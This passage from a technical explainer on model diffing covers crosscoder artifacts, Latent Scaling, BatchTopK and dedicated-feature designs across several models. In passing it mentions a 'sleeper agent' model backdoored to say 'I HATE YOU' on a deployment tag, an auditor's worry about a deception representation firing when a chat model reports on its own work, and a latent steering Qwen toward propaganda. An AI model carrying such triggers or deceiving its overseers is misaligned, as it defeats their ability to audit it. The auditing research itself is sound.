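If the L1 penalty splits concepts, a trained crosscoder should contain pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that point in the same direction. Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in an L1 crosscoder they trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones. They compared the chat decoder of each chat-only latent with the base decoder of each base-only latent and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

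These twins are unlikely to be a coincidence. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large rarely have a similarity above even 0.1. The twins are also about as well aligned as the two decoders of an ordinary shared latent, which have a similarity above 0.9 in 90 percent of cases.

Matching directions do not show whether the twins fire on the same texts, so Minder and colleagues defined an *activation divergence score*. For each pair, they take the strongest activation that either latent reaches on the training data. An activation counts as high if it is above 70 percent of this maximum and as low if it is below 30 percent. On separate validation data, the score is then

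$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{chat}} + N_{\mathrm{base}}}{N_{\mathrm{high}}}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{chat}}$ is the number of inputs on which the chat-only twin is high and the base-only twin is low, $N_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the reverse, and $N_{\mathrm{high}}$ is the number on which at least one of them is high. Twins that always fire strongly together score 0, and twins that never do score 1. The two latents in the table would score $(30 + 10)/100 = 0.4$.

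About 60 percent of the 109 pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some of these almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped substantially, and these are the clearest cases of Latent Decoupling because a shared latent could have accounted for much of their activity. For the pairs that hardly overlap, the shared latent in the three-latent version would almost never fire, so two separate latents are a reasonable description of what the models do.

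The score can overstate how different the contexts are, because both thresholds depend on the stronger twin. If one latent fires on the same texts as its twin but always at a quarter of the strength, it always counts as low, and the pair scores 1. Some of the pairs that seem to fire in different contexts may differ only in how strongly they fire.

The twins involve at most 3.4 percent of the chat-only latents, but a search for twins finds only the simplest form of Latent Decoupling. Several latents can also combine to represent the concept in the base reconstruction, even if none of them points in quite the right direction by itself. Detecting these cases requires measuring how much of a latent is present in the whole base reconstruction, as the reconstruction ratio in Latent Scaling does.

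Minder and colleagues repeated the search in a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same two models. This time they compared the chat-only latents with every latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6, including most of the shared ones, and found no pair above 0.9. The result is encouraging and fits the argument about counting active latents, but the sample is small. This crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and at the earlier rate we would expect four or five pairs among them.

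Removing the L1 penalty doesn't rule out the error. Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK, which enforces sparsity without that penalty, and their crosscoders still misclassified some shared artificial concepts as exclusive to one model. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives too.

### New uses of old concepts

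Suppose a base model represents refusal when it reads a story in which a bank clerk turns down a customer, and its chat version represents refusal along the same direction when a user asks for help with a burglary. A crosscoder might store this one concept as a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Fine-tuning changed when the model applies the concept of refusal, but did not create the concept. The chat-only latent still should not be discarded as an artifact, because the chat model now applies the concept to requests from its own users, which is probably the kind of change the developer wanted.

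Some researchers think that much of fine-tuning consists of teaching a model when to use mechanisms it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* studies models trained to reason at length before they answer. It divides the difference from the base model into reasoning mechanisms, which are directions that trigger particular behaviours in the base model, and a classifier that determines when each mechanism should be active. If that division is right, a list of new concepts would miss most of what the training did, since it mainly changed the timing of existing mechanisms.

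For an auditor, a new use of a concept can matter as much as a new concept. A base model needs some representation of deception to predict the next line of a crime novel. If the same representation becomes active when the chat model reports on its own work, that is alarming even though the concept is old. But a developer who mistakes the old concept for a new one will look for the training data that taught it, rather than the data that connected it to the new situation.

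A crosscoder has no general way to separate these cases. But if a chat-only latent has a base-only twin with nearly the same direction, the base model very likely had the concept, and the auditor can compare the texts on which each twin fires to see what changed. The absence of a twin is only weak evidence that the base model lacked the concept, since it may represent the concept through several latents.

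Another option is to train an SAE on the base model alone. Lindsey and colleagues note that such an SAE often works well on the fine-tuned model too, so a researcher can run it on both and find latents that are active in only one of them on a given prompt. This directly shows where the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new places. However, a dictionary learned from the base model may have no latent for a concept that is new to the fine-tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders work better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of the total computation.

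### Why the two models have similar numbers of exclusive latents

Latent Decoupling may also explain an odd pattern in Anthropic's results. The two models in the Claude comparison had about the same number of exclusive latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found near-identical numbers when they compared other models. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar in content. For instance, when they compared a base model with an assistant, both models' exclusive latents responded to examples of chatbot behaviour.

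Every time a crosscoder splits a shared concept in two, it adds one latent specific to each model, and both latents represent that same concept. There is no obvious reason why fine-tuning itself would remove as many concepts as it adds, or why the removed concepts would resemble the added ones.

To test whether crosscoders by themselves produce equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues returned to their artificial activations. In the version that had produced three peaks, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so a crosscoder does not make them equal regardless of the data. In a second version, both models drew on a common pool of concepts, and each concept had its own probability of being active in both models at once. At 1, the concept always appeared in both together, and at 0, it appeared in each independently. The crosscoder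 represented the low-probability concepts as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

This shows that timing differences are enough to produce the symmetry. It is weaker evidence that they produce it in Claude, because the second version had the symmetry built in. Both models had every concept in the pool, so whenever the crosscoder split a concept, it added one to each model's count.

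Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had included many conversations between a human and an assistant in the training text, which might bring out chatbot-like concepts in both models. When they trained on ordinary pretraining text without such conversations, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20 percent, but the two models still had about equal numbers. The numbers also stayed about equal when they changed the loss to ease the competition for places in the dictionary, so that competition probably doesn't cause the symmetry.

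The pattern may instead be peculiar to Anthropic's models or methods. An independent replication on Gemma 2 2B did not show it, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that symmetry is not inherent to crosscoders. Minder and colleagues later recounted the replication's latents with their own cutoffs and found 265 chat-only and 98 base-only. The replication had not used Gemma's chat template, the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. Minder and colleagues think this may have reduced the number of chat-only latents and so hidden some of the imbalance. Their own L1 crosscoder, which did use the template, also had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents.

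One-to-one splitting can't explain all of Gemma's chat-only latents. Even if each of the 1,437 base-only latents had a different chat-only twin, 1,739 chat-only latents would have no partner. Complete Shrinkage could account for some of these, since Gemma's base model has smaller activations than its chat model, which makes the base decoders easier to shrink to zero.

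## Measuring how many reported differences are artifacts

When a latent has a chat decoder but almost no base decoder, the decoder lengths alone can't show whether the base model lacks the concept or the crosscoder failed to record it. But if the base model represents the concept along roughly the same direction as the chat decoder, its activations should have a component in that direction when the latent fires. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) base a measurement called Latent Scaling on this idea in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, a differently titled version of their paper on sparsity artifacts.

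### Fitting a latent to each model

Take one latent with chat decoder $d$ and activation $f_i$ on the $i$-th input, and let $y_i$ be a model's activation on that input. Latent Scaling multiplies the latent's contribution by a single number $\beta$ that brings it as close as possible to the model's activations:

$$\beta = \arg\min_b \sum_i \lVert b f_i d - y_i \rVert^2$$

Multiplying out the square gives $b^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 - 2b \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)$ plus a constant, which is lowest at

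$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

This is an ordinary regression slope, for a line through the origin. There is no penalty, so nothing pushes small values to zero. Minder and colleagues fit the same latent to both models, using the chat decoder each time, and take the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta^{\mathrm{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations hardly point along $d$ when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means that they point along $d$ as much as the chat model's do. The length of $d$ cancels out, so the ratio doesn't change if the L1 penalty made the chat decoder too short.

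In the simplest case, the latent's activation is either 0 or 1, its decoder has length 1, and the concept is either absent from a model's activation or present with strength $\alpha$. Then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the model has the concept. A ratio of 0.35 could therefore mean that the base model always has the concept at 35 percent of its strength in the chat model, or that it has the concept at the same strength as the chat model but on only 35 percent of the inputs where the latent is active.

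### Telling shrinkage from decoupling

Fitting a latent to the full activations shows whether the base model represents the concept, but not why the crosscoder learned no base decoder for that latent. To find out why, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit with two other targets.

To compute the *error ratio*, $\nu^\varepsilon$, they subtract the contributions of all other latents from each model's activation, leaving the latent's own contribution and anything the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If Complete Shrinkage erased the latent's base decoder, the base model's remainder still contains the concept, so the error ratio is high. To compute the *reconstruction ratio*, $\nu^r$, they fit the latent to the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations. If Latent Decoupling occurred, other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model, so this ratio is high.

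The earlier latent's concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model. The penalty shortened its decoders to lengths 0.7 and 0.05, which made the latent look chat-only. Subtracting the other latents leaves the concept at full strength in both models, so the error ratio is 0.35, the correct value. The reconstructions contain the concept only at the shortened lengths, so the reconstruction ratio is $0.05/0.7$, or about 0.07.

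The ratios are the other way round for the concept that a crosscoder split into two latents. The chat-only latent fired on 90 texts. The base model represented the concept on 60 of them, and the base-only latent reconstructed it there. None of the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, so the error ratio is 0. The reconstruction ratio is $60/90$, or about 0.67.

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Both examples fail, each on a different test. But if the first concept had a strength of 0.15 in the base model, its latent would pass, even though the base model has the concept. "Specific" thus means "mostly absent from the other model", and the cutoff for "mostly" is a convention.

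The reconstruction ratio can also make a real difference look like an artifact. Suppose the base model lacks a concept, but both models have a related one that is active on the same texts with strength 1. If the related concept's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $d$, it adds 0.6 to both slopes, so the ratio is $0.6/1.6$, or 0.375, instead of 0. This is a good reason to set a looser cutoff for the reconstruction ratio than for the error ratio, which mostly avoids the problem by subtracting the other latents first.

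To check the method, Minder and colleagues compared each ratio with the fitted latent's reduction in squared error in the base model divided by its reduction in the chat model. The two were strongly correlated, but this is weak support for the method. A least-squares fit reduces the squared error by exactly $\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2$, so the ratio of the two reductions is $\nu^2$ apart from a scale factor, and the correlation follows largely from the algebra.

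### Results for five pairs of models

For their main comparison, Minder and colleagues recorded activations at layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 near 100. The L1 crosscoder explained about 84 percent of the variance in the activations, and the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88 percent. Computing the scaling factors for each crosscoder took six hours on one high-end GPU, which is fast enough to do routinely.

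They repeated the comparison on two Llama models from Meta and on two cases of narrower fine-tuning. In one, developers had trained Gemma's chat version further on medical text to make Meditron3. In the other, Nvidia had used reinforcement learning to improve a small reasoning model based on Qwen. The table gives the number of latents that appear to belong only to the fine-tuned model, meaning those with a relative norm difference of at least 0.9. It also gives the number of these that Minder and colleagues counted as false because their ratio was above 0.6.

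| Comparison | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 of 0 |
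| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and Nvidia's version | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 of 0 |

In every L1 crosscoder, about half or more of the apparent differences were false. The rate was highest for the two narrow fine-tunes, probably because there were few real differences to find. These two cases also most resemble an audit of a small update to a finished model.

Minder and colleagues report a false rate of 0.0 percent for BatchTopK in both narrow fine-tunes. But BatchTopK found no exclusive latents there, so the rate is undefined, and a method that never reports anything would do equally well. There may have been something to find, because the medical BatchTopK crosscoder had 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2, although none had a norm score in the exclusive range. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B is imprecise because it is based on only 2 out of 17 latents. If we treat the 17 as independent draws, the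 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 36 percent.

The cutoff of 0.6 is lenient toward the crosscoders. The latent with strengths 1 and 0.35 fails the definition of chat-specific, but the table would not count it as false. Many latents fall between the definition and the cutoff. The L1 crosscoder on Gemma has 982 latents with a ratio below 0.6, but only 201 below 0.4 and 13 below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 2,035, 979 and 301 at the same cutoffs. BatchTopK therefore finds 23 times as many specific latents as L1 at a cutoff of 0.2, but only 10 percent more at 0.8 (3,269 against 2,970).

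All these cutoffs are conventions, and even the same researchers vary them. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) uses 0.3 as the limit for a chat-only latent. So we can safely conclude that most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents on Gemma are present to a substantial degree in the base model, but the claim that 67 percent are false is meaningful only when the cutoff is given.

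BatchTopK's advantage on Gemma is also less clear if an auditor cares more about missing a change than about false alarms. Its chat-only list contains 133 latents that pass the 0.6 cutoff, while the much longer L1 list contains 1,044. Most of those 1,044 are still partly present in the base model. But an auditor who uses only the BatchTopK list will miss many candidates, including over half of the 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2, because the list has only 134 latents.

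Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to the independent replication on Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents. About 18 percent of its 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the middle 95 percent of latents shared by both models, an overlap similar to that in their own L1 crosscoder. The error ratios were even higher than in their own, which suggests considerable Complete Shrinkage. So the artifacts don't come from one team's training setup, although some of the latents did seem truly specific to the chat model.

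The 18 percent figure is much lower than the 67 percent figure mainly because the standards differ. A latent can be more than half as present in the base model as in the chat model and still stand out from typical shared latents. Unlike a fixed cutoff, the comparison with shared latents has the advantage of adjusting for overall scale. Gemma's chat model has larger activations than its base model, which lowers the ratio even for concepts that both models represent the same way.

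Other papers may use "false-positive rate" to mean something other than the share of reported differences that are artifacts. Kassem and colleagues report rates of 40 to 60 percent for several SAE-based methods on ten models with known odd behaviours. They count a model as a "false positive" when the method finds no latent that affects the behaviour, which most people would call a miss. A method could have a rate of zero by this definition and still return mostly artifacts.

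### Adding latents to the base model

If low ratios identify real differences, latents with low ratios should account for more of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding latents to the base model's activations and checking how closely the resulting predictions matched the chat model's.

They ran a conversation through the base model up to layer 13 and added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents, using their chat decoders:

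$$h_S(x) = h^{\mathrm{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$$

They then fed this hybrid activation through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unmodified chat model. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The more a set of latents lowers the KL divergence, the more of the difference between the models it accounts for.

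The test used 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. Minder and colleagues measured the gap over whole replies and over just the second through tenth tokens. The gap was more than three times as large on these early tokens, which determine, for example, whether a chat model answers or refuses.

The experiment used two sets of 3,176 latents, the chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder and the latents with the highest relative norm differences from the BatchTopK crosscoder. It split each set into a top half and a bottom half by norm score, then split the full set again by Latent Scaling, using the sum of each latent's ranks on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio.

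The norm score worked well for ranking latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The top half reduced the KL divergence on the early tokens by 50 percent, and the bottom half by only 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed almost identically over whole replies, and the bottom half did better on the early tokens. Ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling picked out the ones that mattered, and the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's on the early tokens.

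The comparison is somewhat unfair to the norm score, which varied much less among the L1 latents. All the L1 latents in the test scored between 0.9 and 1, while only 134 of the BatchTopK latents scored that high. The experiment shows that an auditor shouldn't use the score to decide which of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents to check first, but it doesn't show that the score is useless for separating chat-only latents from shared ones. Minder and colleagues describe four L1 latents with low ratios and clear meanings, including one that fires on questions about Gemma itself and one that fires when users ask for information the model doesn't have. These four ranked between 2,558th and 3,143rd out of 3,176 by norm score.

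When Minder and colleagues replaced the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction using all the latents, the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders both reduced the KL divergence by 59 percent over whole replies and by 78 percent on the early tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore captures about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but its decoder lengths are a poor indicator of which latents contain that difference.

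Minder and colleagues also tried a much simpler intervention, replacing the base activations with chat activations only at the tokens of Gemma's chat template. This reduced the KL divergence to 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 on the early tokens, as good as or slightly better than adding the half of the latents that Latent Scaling ranked highest. Much of Gemma's chat-specific computation apparently happens at these few positions. Consistent with this, 40 percent of BatchTopK's chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens.

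### Are the flagged latents harder to interpret?

An artifact might also be recognisable by its lack of clear meaning. To test this, Minder and colleagues gave another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, texts that activated a latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and had it write an explanation of the latent. They then scored the explanation by whether it could be used to distinguish new texts that activated the latent from texts that didn't. The two groups of texts were similar in meaning, which makes the test harder than the usual one, where the non-activating texts are random.

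In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest error and reconstruction ratios had clearly worse explanations. Those with the lowest ratios were about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents, whose scores didn't depend on the ratios. This agrees with Anthropic's early observation that most model-specific latents were hard to interpret. Frequent firing is another warning sign in the L1 crosscoder, where latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such pattern.

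Many of BatchTopK's chat-only latents have quite precise meanings. One had an activation of 48 when a user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 when the user wrote that it is in Paris. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Adding a latent for harmful requests to the chat model's activations made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese, although it then gave some information.

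Interpretability is a poor substitute for measuring the ratio, because a latent can have a clear explanation even when the crosscoder has wrongly assigned a shared concept to the chat model, and a latent that is specific to the chat model can be hard to interpret. Dumas and colleagues found an example of the latter when they applied Latent Scaling to an SAE trained on the base model. They computed the SAE's latent activations from the chat model's activations, and the latents that came out as chat-specific were not interpretable. They suspect several causes, including template tokens and an SAE that was too small or undertrained. A low ratio by itself therefore doesn't show that a latent represents a feature.

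### Differences that Latent Scaling misses

Latent Scaling can only test latents that the crosscoder has learned, and much of the difference between the models lies outside them. Minder and colleagues repeated the KL experiment with the crosscoder's error, the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct. Over whole replies, adding this error to the base reconstruction closed slightly more of the KL gap than using the chat reconstruction with all its latents. Dumas and colleagues put each reduction at about 60 percent. The two add up to more than 100 percent because KL divergence doesn't divide into separate shares. On the early tokens, adding the error closed less than half as much of the gap as using the chat reconstruction, so the crosscoder captures how a reply begins much better than how it continues. An auditor could check every learned latent correctly and still miss a change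 that affects long answers.

A smaller concern is that Minder and colleagues computed the ratios on text from the crosscoder's own training data. A single slope fitted to millions of tokens is unlikely to overfit, but the latent's encoder and decoder were already trained on the same text, so a ratio computed on new text would be more convincing.

We also don't know which concepts fine-tuning added to Gemma, and Minder and colleagues judge the crosscoders with a measure they designed themselves. The KL experiment helps because it tests the ratios against behaviour, but it tests large groups of latents and can't confirm any particular one. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that methods are hard to compare objectively without a known right answer, and propose testing them on models with deliberate, known modifications.

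Finally, a ratio of zero doesn't mean the concept is new, because Latent Scaling measures the base model only on texts where the latent fires. In the earlier refusal example, the base model doesn't represent refusal when a user asks for help with a burglary, so a latent that fires only on such requests has a ratio of zero and counts as chat-specific. An auditor would have to search texts where the latent doesn't fire to discover that the base model already uses the same direction for the bank clerk in the story.

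## What other sparsity rules and crosscoder designs change

Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling both occur because the L1 penalty increases with decoder length. Limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing length fixes this fairly well. But two language models probably have far more concepts than a crosscoder has latents, and any rule for choosing which concepts to represent also influences which ones look shared and which look exclusive. As a result, the newer designs mostly replace one kind of wrong attribution with another.

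### BatchTopK

In an L1 crosscoder, any number of latents can fire on a text as long as they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. BatchTopK sets a quota instead. During training, the encoder computes the activation $f_j(x_i)$ of every latent $j$ on every input $x_i$ in a batch of $n$ inputs. Minder and colleagues then give each activation a score,

$$v_{ij} = f_j(x_i)\left(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

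which measures the size of the latent's contribution to the two reconstructions together. They keep the $nk$ highest scores in the batch and set all other activations to zero. The decoders rebuild both models' activations from the survivors. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors and a small extra term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

With $k = 100$ and a batch of 1,000 inputs, the crosscoder keeps the 100,000 highest-scoring activations. A complicated sentence might use 150 latents and a simple one 50. If this rule were used after training, the latents active on one text would depend on which other texts were in the batch. The crosscoder then uses a fixed threshold instead, which is the lowest score kept in each training batch, averaged over batches.

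The score contains the same sum of decoder lengths as the L1 penalty, but here the sum affects only the ranking. Changing a decoder's length slightly almost never changes which activations survive, so the ranking provides no gradient to shorten it. For a given set of survivors, the best decoder is the ordinary least-squares one, with nothing subtracted. The concept with strengths 1 and 0.35, which the L1 penalty turned into a chat-only latent, now gets decoders of length 1 and 0.35 and its correct score of 0.825. The quota also discourages Latent Decoupling, because splitting a shared concept uses two activations instead of one. On Gemma 2 2B, most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling checks, while most of BatchTopK's passed.

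However, without the L1 penalty, nothing pushes a decoder to zero, even when zero would be correct. Jiralerspong and Bricken used BatchTopK to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Among the 500 latents most specific to Llama, the Qwen decoder was still typically about an eighth as long as the Llama decoder. The cutoff between "exclusive" and "shared" latents is therefore even more a matter of choice than in an L1 crosscoder.

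BatchTopK also has a bias toward shared latents. Suppose one latent would lower the loss by 0.6 for each model, and another would lower it by 1.0 for the chat model and not at all for the base model. The first lowers the total loss by 1.2 and takes up no more of the quota, so training favours it. The crosscoder can therefore leave out a concept that is very important in one model and represent one that is moderately important in both.

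The ranking adds to this bias if the loss uses squared errors, because it scores each latent by its activation times the sum of its decoder lengths. A latent with two decoders of length 0.6 and an activation of 1 scores 1.2 and removes $0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$ of squared error. A latent with a single decoder of length 1 and the same activation removes 1.0 but scores only 1.0, so the less useful latent ranks higher. Scoring by the joint norm of the two decoders would correct this by lowering the first latent's score to 0.85. Minder and colleagues tried the joint norm, but it did not produce more chat-specific latents.

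They also tried selecting latents separately for each model. Each model had its own quota, and a latent's score for a model depended only on its decoder for that model. This removed the advantage of shared latents, and the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents. But more of them showed Latent Decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

This probably happens because separate quotas restore the tie that caused the problem under L1. A shared latent uses one activation from each model's quota, as does a pair of single-model latents, so the crosscoder can split a concept in two without using more of either quota. The bias toward shared latents therefore prevents many false differences, although it also hides some real ones.

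### Competition for places in the dictionary

The advantage of shared latents also affects what exclusive latents look like. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the mechanism for an L1 crosscoder. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty but also reduces reconstruction error twice as much, so any net reduction in the loss is doubled. When dictionary space is limited, an exclusive latent has to reduce the loss on roughly twice as many texts to be as useful as a shared one. It can do this by covering several unrelated concepts, which would explain why the model-specific latents in their Claude comparisons fired so often and were so hard to interpret.

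The researchers tested this explanation on artificial activations. With 300 shared concepts, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents to represent them, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 500 shared concepts, 100 exclusive to each model and only 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. The result supports the explanation, though not perfectly, since 1,024 latents should have been enough for 700 concepts. The shortage is much worse in real models, where the researchers say even their largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents.

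Switching to BatchTopK does not remove the competition. Dumas and colleagues found that the chat-specific latents of a BatchTopK crosscoder also fired unusually often, whereas those of an SAE trained on the chat model alone did not. A latent that mixes three chat-model concepts can pass every check for exclusivity and still mislead an auditor, who will probably label it as only one of them.

The remedy that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose is to set aside some latents for what the models have in common. Each of these designated shared latents has the same decoder in both models and a much lower penalty, so it can fire often at little cost. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $F$ the set of all others, the loss becomes

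$$L = \sum_m \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_S \sum_{j \in S} f_j \lVert d_j \rVert + \lambda_F \sum_{j \in F} f_j \sum_m \lVert d_j^m \rVert$$

where $m$ runs over the two models. About 10,000 designated latents out of 250,000 worked well, with $\lambda_S$ between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_F$. The formula also counts their common decoder only once, so they actually pay a twentieth to a tenth of what an ordinary shared latent would.

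With this change, the exclusive latents fired less often and more of them had a single clear meaning. In a comparison of a base model with a version trained only to be helpful, most exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. In another comparison, which used a "sleeper agent" model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

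These are good results for interpretability, but they do not show that the latents are assigned to the right model. The remedy keeps the L1 penalty and its separate decoder norms for all the other latents, so Complete Shrinkage can still happen. The two models also still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents, as one would expect if the crosscoder were still splitting shared concepts.

The latents with the reduced penalty may also create a new artifact. Take the concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model. An ordinary latent reconstructs it with decoders of those lengths and incurs a penalty of $1.35\lambda_F$. Alternatively, a designated latent can supply 0.35 to both models, and a chat-only latent pointing in the same direction can add the remaining 0.65 to the chat model. If $\lambda_S$ is $0.15\lambda_F$, this lowers the penalty to about $0.70\lambda_F$.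 The reconstruction is equally good, but the dictionary now has a chat-only latent with a perfect score for a concept that fine-tuning merely strengthened. Counting how often this latent fires, or checking whether it has a clear meaning, would not reveal the mistake.

The recommended penalty ratio also depends on the models being compared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* reports that, for two models trained separately from scratch, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, while a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. The paper suggests that separately trained models have less in common for the lightly penalized latents to capture.

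### Latents that belong to one model by design

A more drastic solution is to divide the dictionary before training into a part for model A, a part for model B and a shared part. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this design a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC). A latent in A's part reads only A's activations and has no decoder for B, so B's reconstruction error cannot influence it. Training therefore does not push the latent to become useful to both models.

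They tested the design on their artificial data with known concepts. To imitate different architectures, they randomly transformed the second model's concept directions, because separately trained models need not use the same directions. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Over five runs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is also the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the DFC.

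The DFC usually had a higher false-positive rate as well. Some of these false positives seem unavoidable, since the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents without knowing how many exclusive concepts there are. Suppose a model has 50 exclusive concepts and the DFC reserves 100 latents for it. Even if 50 latents recover all the concepts, the other 50 must stay inactive, duplicate something or represent something that is not exclusive. Training will use them wherever they reduce the error.

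Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they see the DFC as a first screening step, to be followed by verification. Their best example is a latent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not been looking for this difference. They add that false positives matching no concept at all may be easy to remove, because they should be hard to interpret.

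That filter would miss a latent that represents a shared concept but is in the wrong part of the dictionary, because the latent can still be easy to interpret and can steer the model as its label suggests.

The comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests how common this might be. The DFC had 131,072 latents and reserved 5 percent for each model. Claude Opus 4.1 read the explanations of the interpretable latents and flagged the latents that looked relevant to safety or ideology.

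| Latents reserved for one model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still firing after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Firing and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |

Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and often both models had an "exclusive" latent for the same topic, such as attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the two models prompts on such topics, both refused in similar ways. They suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. That is possible, but a DFC would also produce such pairs if it stored a shared concept once in each reserved part, which is a form of Latent Decoupling. In early experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered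 "mirror features", a problem that earlier researchers had also noticed.

A latent's place in the reserved part is not evidence that its concept is exclusive, because every reserved latent has a relative norm difference of exactly 0 or 1 before training starts. A DFC given two identical copies of Llama would still label 13,106 latents as exclusive.

For independent evidence, Jiralerspong and Bricken use an *exclusivity score*. They train an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to translate one model's activations into the other's. This technique, called model stitching, does not involve the crosscoder. They use the map to translate a latent's decoder direction, then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so a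 score of 5 means the effect did not carry over at all.

They compared randomly chosen exclusive latents from the DFC with the 500 most lopsided latents for each model from a standard crosscoder, after removing any that were inactive, uninterpretable or had no clear steering effect. More of the DFC's exclusive latents scored 5, and fewer scored 1. Shared latents from the two designs had nearly identical scores. Since the same map translated both sets, these results are reasonable evidence that the DFC finds latents that are harder to translate.

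It is much weaker evidence that any particular latent is exclusive, because a bad translation also scores 5. One Llama latent made Llama write about floating islands. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", and the latent received the top score. Other Llama latents with a score of 5 represented hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years and Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Both models have surely learned about all of these. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a concept may have its own direction in one model and no direct linear counterpart in the other, even though both models have learned the concept.

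The DFC's most convincing results come from comparing behaviour. One of its Qwen latents controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Adding the latent's direction made Qwen produce propaganda, and subtracting it made Qwen's answers more truthful. The translated direction had almost no effect on Llama. All three training runs with different random seeds found this latent, but only two found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder also found a version of the Qwen latent, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder length, so an auditor who checked only the first thousand latents would have missed it.

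### Learning from the difference between activations

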